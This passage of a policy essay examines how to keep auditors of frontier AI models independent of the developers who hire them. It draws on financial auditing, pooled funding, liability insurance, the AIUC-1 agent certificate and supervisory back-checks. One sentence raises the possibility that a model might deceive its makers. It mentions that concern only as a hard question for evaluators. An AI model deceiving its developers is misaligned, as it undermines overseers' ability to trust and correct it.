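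In later experiments, disclosure did reduce bias when advisors could build a reputation and readers got feedback, and when investors could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt that these results carry over to real professions. Advisors in those experiments often knew so much about the true value that bad advice was plainly a lie, and feedback exposed it or automatic penalties punished it. A doctor who consults for a drug company, however, can sincerely believe in its drug. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars and found that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse even when advisors care about their reputations. They suggest that competition for clients may make compulsory disclosure unnecessary. AI auditors, however, compete for business from developers, while other people need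 the truth.

AI evaluations have the feature that worries Cain and Banker. Readers rarely learn the right answer, and an evaluator can usually defend a mild conclusion in good faith. The comparison has limits, since auditing a frontier model is very different from guessing the value of a coin jar, and an insurer's analyst will read a report more warily than a student reads a note. Disclosure is more useful to people who can act on it. In 2000 the SEC made auditors' consulting fees public, which gave researchers the data to test whether those fees affected audits. A regulator could use similar disclosures to decide which evaluators to disqualify.

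### Limits on other work, new jobs and length of service

Sarbanes-Oxley also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Such a ban removes the fear of losing a consulting contract, and it stops a vendor from judging its own work. Studies disagree about how much harm consulting fees do, but self-review is a problem regardless of fees. A vendor that missed a flaw while designing a safeguard will probably miss it again while auditing it. A complete ban could leave some developers with no qualified auditor, because the field is small. Barring vendors only from auditing safeguards they helped design or test would keep most of the benefit.

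A cooling-off period is a compulsory wait before somebody moves between an auditor and its client. American law bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found in 2004 that companies whose officers or directors included former partners of their audit firm relied more on estimates that managers can adjust to raise reported profits. This is a worrying correlation, but it doesn't prove cause. In AI, a long wait would waste knowledge, since a researcher who leaves a developer may know little about its current models two years later. Evaluators could keep more of that knowledge by letting new recruits work immediately on every company except their former employer, provided they have sold their shares.

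Rotation limits how long an auditor can serve one client, which makes friendship between them less likely and reduces the value of future fees. Rotation is weak protection by itself, since Gujarat's old rules already limited auditors to three years at a plant. But it can help when the next auditor looks closely at the last one's work. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang reported in 2014 that when Chinese companies had to change the partner in charge of their audit, auditors demanded more corrections in the departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first. Apparently, the old partner fixed problems before a colleague saw the files, and the new one noticed problems the old one had let pass.

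Changing the whole firm is more disruptive. Italy required listed companies to change audit firms every nine years, and Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that the quality of reported profits was lower in a new firm's first three years than later. New auditors don't yet know where to look for problems. Rotating the lead evaluator within a firm is therefore more practical for frontier AI at present. If a developer does change firms, the new firm should get its predecessor's working papers.

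Requiring a named person to sign the report doesn't remove the auditor's financial ties to the client, but it gives the signer more to lose. Evidence that signing improves audits is mixed. Audits improved after British partners began signing, but a 2014 study by Allen Blay and colleagues found no clear improvement from a similar Dutch rule. Names can still help readers by letting them track a signer's record. Robert Knechel, Ann Vanstraelen and Mikko Zerni found in 2015 that Swedish partners who were lenient with one client tended to be lenient with others, and that investors took this into account. Readers would have much less evidence about an AI evaluator who signs three reports in a career than about an accountant who signs dozens.

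### Letting somebody else choose or pay

Random assignment removes the reward for leniency more directly than any rule on fees, because a developer that dislikes a report has no say in the next appointment. The Gujarat experiment tested the method only together with other changes. Random assignment is also harder to apply to frontier AI than to factory pollution, because an auditor chosen at random may know nothing about biology or may have close ties to a competitor. A workable scheme would draw at random from the evaluators qualified for a particular risk and let the developer object on a few stated grounds. Objections would need a tight limit, because a developer that can veto two of three qualified evaluators can choose its auditor.

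With a pooled fund, developers no longer pay their auditors directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors, so no single developer could punish an assessor by withholding a fee. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference. But all the contributors might share an interest in mild reports, and any of them could leave if the scheme is voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money, which would be convenient but awkward because the Forum is the developers' own industry body.

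Their model is the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a brewery boiler exploded in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded the first of these associations to inspect and insure boilers. When TÜV Rheinland failed to notice PIP's fraudulent breast implants, it was working under different incentives, because the manufacturer picked and paid its inspector.

A regulator can make the contributions compulsory by charging a levy. The European Union charges the largest online platforms a fee for supervising them, capped at 0.05% of worldwide annual net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar levy would exempt an AI developer that was spending more than it earned, however dangerous its models, so computing power or capital spending would be a better basis. Meta and TikTok challenged the European fee, and in September 2025 the EU's General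 Court ruled that the Commission had set out the method for calculating it in the wrong kind of legal act. Politicians could also use a levy to reduce the auditors' funding by cutting the rate.

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a plan by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh that combines several of these ideas. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee audit firms, collect an industry fee and assign auditors to audits. Participating developers would not choose their auditors or pay them directly. Because the fee is opt-in, though, a developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on an audit. Garcia and Siegel Singh favor private auditors because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own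 expertise. But a federal clearinghouse could come under the same political pressure when it assigned auditors.

Government institutes that test models themselves, such as the British and American ones, need no fee from developers. Thurnherr and colleagues think public bodies should do more where a failure would do great harm, the work needs secret information, or both developers and private evaluators have poor incentives. They also warn of high costs and slow hiring. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes getting around the hiring problem with a federally funded laboratory that could recruit from the same pool of people as industry. But the laboratory would also develop standards intended to help American companies, which would give it a reason to be lenient with them.

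Public money does not guarantee openness either. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that federal agencies faced a lawsuit in September 2026 amid complaints that they had revealed very little about how they test frontier models. The allegation that the testing could be hiding corruption is unproven, but outsiders can't check it without knowing what the tests are. Capacity is also a problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. It suggests pairing a security research organisation such as RAND with a civil liberties group. This would broaden the evaluators' loyalties as well as their skills.

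### Why an insurer might want the truth

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and non-resident fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers should be required to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer or hire an evaluator to do it. It would have a financial reason to judge the risk accurately, since it would lose money on claims if it underestimated it and lose the customer to a rival if it overestimated it. It would also have a reason to keep monitoring the developer after the policy starts, and could make coverage depend on the developer fixing problems.

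One precedent is the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because electrical fires were costing them money. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. A frontier model can harm people who never used it, so customers press less hard for safety. Insurers have also estimated risks well with little data. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that American nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years.

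The argument works only for losses the insurer would pay. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and a developer has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $1 million. A precaution that halves the chance would save society an expected $50 million a year, but the insurer only $500,000. If the precaution cost $10 million, the insurer would not press for it. A larger policy would help, but only up to the amount the insurer has the capital to pay. For a $50 million accident, the same insurer would bear the whole loss and so have a financial reason to prevent it.

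Weil accepts this limit. He wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he wants the government to supervise the extreme risks. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment of models during tests, reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

Insurers can't be sure what to charge because there are few past claims. If six developers operated for three years without a catastrophe, the resulting 18 developer-years of experience would, at the usual 95% confidence level, rule out only an annual chance of catastrophe above about 15% for each developer, even if the risk had stayed constant. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before any had been lost, and can charge more where the evidence is thin. They would have to rely on evaluations instead of claims, so the accuracy of their prices would depend on the evaluators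 they hired.

Insurers' experience with computer security is discouraging. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' precautions. In AI, insurers often can't see which models a client runs or whether its safety controls exist. Trout is more hopeful because cyber insurers have begun scanning clients' systems continuously, but also describes a worse practice. After some attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of carelessness. This reduced the insurer's chance of paying a claim, but made it harder for the client to learn from the attack.

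Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* in Tech Policy Press. If the law requires insurance that nobody will sell, large developers may insure themselves through a subsidiary, with no outsider's money at risk. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company but did this research before joining it, suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani et al., 2026), which Trout co-wrote, develops the idea and proposes that the mutual enforce standards and review incidents. The owners would understand the technology, but they would also be competitors with a shared interest in low premiums.

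For bigger losses, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which each developer pays part of the cost of a catastrophe that another causes, which gives rivals a reason to watch one another. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Under either proposal, more money would depend on an honest assessment, though still not enough to cover the worst cases.

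All these schemes depend on liability. If courts or legislators protect developers from claims, the developers' insurers have less to lose from a bad assessment. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reported in November that officials on the president's AI task force wanted to ease liability so that companies would reveal more. Companies may well talk more freely if they can't be sued for what they say, but protection that also covered the harm itself would remove the insurer's reason to ask hard questions.

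### The AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already sells a small version of the insurance model. It certifies, audits and insures AI agents, according to Schellman, its first accredited auditor. The company's standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses use. Certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests at least every quarter, according to Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company that holds the certificate.

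Desai reports that AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants also jointly offer AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how a service company controls things like data security. A SOC 2 report can show that only authorised staff can change an agent's settings, while the AIUC-1 tests show what the agent does when somebody tries to trick it. Quarterly testing also addresses the problem of a certificate remaining in force after the version it describes has been replaced.

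The insurance could make the certificate more reliable if whoever certifies an agent also pays when it fails. That incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears and whether the client buys the insurance. The client still pays for the certificate, and AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and earns more as more companies pass. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had an AI product certified and is joining the group of companies that helps shape the standard. Industry experience improves a standard, but no outside body acts as an intermediary between AIUC and its customers. The certificate also covers business agents, so it offers little evidence about whether a frontier model could help build a weapon.

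### Supervising the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board can fine auditors or bar them from auditing those companies. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds it, and the SEC appoints its members. It inspects the largest firms every year and reads the files of selected audits, so auditors have to consider that someone the client does not control may check their work.

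There is fairly good evidence that inspecting auditors helps. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their auditors, so a 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to inspection with those whose auditors were not. Auditors whom the board could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also appeared to manipulate profits less. The countries differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that auditors work harder when somebody might check.

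Supervisors can have conflicts of interest too. Employees of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, at least one of whom hoped for a job at KPMG, helped the firm obtain confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. The board's future is also uncertain. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have merged it into the SEC, though the provision was dropped in the Senate.

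Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. They also propose several grades of accreditation, with endorsements for particular specialities, so that a firm could qualify to test hacking skills without expertise in virology. In the meantime, they want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund published assessments of auditors' work. Accreditation shows that an auditor was competent when it applied, but it is little evidence of the quality of any particular report. It can also shut out newcomers.

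A government needs far fewer experts to check a sample of AI audits, as the PCAOB does with audits of public companies, than to do all the audits itself. This partly answers Weil's objection that a government able to supervise AI auditors well would hardly need them.

Back-checks would supply the sample. In the earlier example of an auditor tempted to soften a report, honesty became the more profitable choice once the chance of exposure passed 12%. If a second team checks a fifth of all audits and catches half of the softened reports it sees, the chance of exposure is 10%, which is too low. If it catches 80% of them, the chance rises to 16%, which is enough. Random assignment would lower the chance of exposure needed. If it cut the expected cost of a harsh report from $2.4 million to $400,000, a 2% chance would be enough.

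A second team that back-checks an AI audit needs the same version of the model and the same access as the first, so the developer must keep a copy. The back-check should cover facts the second team can establish, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and whether rerunning them gives similar scores. Paying auditors for agreeing with the back-check, as in the Gujarat study of pollution readings, would be risky when the question is whether a model might deceive its makers, because two evaluators could both earn the bonus by giving the conventional answer.

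### What a year of audits might cost

Suppose a public fund commissions two audits a year of each of six frontier developers, at $3 million an audit. A second team rechecks a fifth of the audits for half the price each. These figures are invented, but the price of an audit is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for thorough work.

| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 6 developers × 2 audits × $3 million | $36 million |
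| Back-checks | 20% of 12 audits × $1.5 million | $3.6 million |
| Total | | $39.6 million |

A fifth of 12 is 2.4, so the fund would commission two back-checks in some years and three in others. Split equally, the total is $6.6 million per developer, less than the smallest contribution Koivula and Tlaie suggest. It is about a tenth of what Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest each year. The total leaves out the fund's staff, the supervisory body, security and the developers' own time. It also assumes developers provide free computing for the tests, which could be expensive for agents that work for days.

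Developers would pay a compulsory levy, based on computing power, into a fund. The fund would draw each auditor from those accredited for the relevant risk. The supervisory body would separately choose the teams for the back-checks, without telling the auditor in advance. The regulator and the developer's independent directors would see the full report. The public would get a version with secrets removed, a list of what was missing and a statement from the auditor on whether the removals affected its conclusions. The supervisory body would publish the results of back-checks under each auditor's name.

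This arrangement could make auditors too dependent on the fund. If four firms shared the audits equally, each would earn $9 million a year from the fund and perhaps very little elsewhere, so the fund would have more power over them than any developer has now. It would need published rules for dropping an auditor and a right of appeal. Without these, a government that favoured the industry could replace strict auditors with lenient ones.

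### Different safeguards for different work

A platform has good reason to choose and pay its own moderators, because it needs them to apply its rules every day, so random assignment would achieve little. Moderators need protection from impossible quotas, proper medical care, and a client that remains liable for their conditions if the vendor collapses. Users need to be able to appeal to someone other than the person who made the decision. Back-checks would help if an outside team did them on a sample of posts in each language and published the error rates, since platforms currently check their own vendors' work.

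The developer can also keep commissioning its own red-teaming, because it wants to know where its model breaks. A long relationship helps, since a team that knows the system finds subtler faults. The main risk is that the developer ignores the findings. The contract should therefore let the red team warn a regulator if the developer leaves a grave danger unfixed, and the developer should record what it did about each serious finding. The red team should not certify those fixes to the public.

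Public audits need the most expensive protections, because the people who rely on them can't choose or dismiss the auditor. Somebody other than the developer should pick the auditor and control the payment, the auditor should have the right to publish its findings, and a supervisor should be able to repeat the work. Government institutes are the natural choice for tests that need classified knowledge of weapons, but a second body should check their work. For an ordinary business AI agent, a certificate backed by an insurer's money may be enough if the insurer covers the kind of harm the agent could do.
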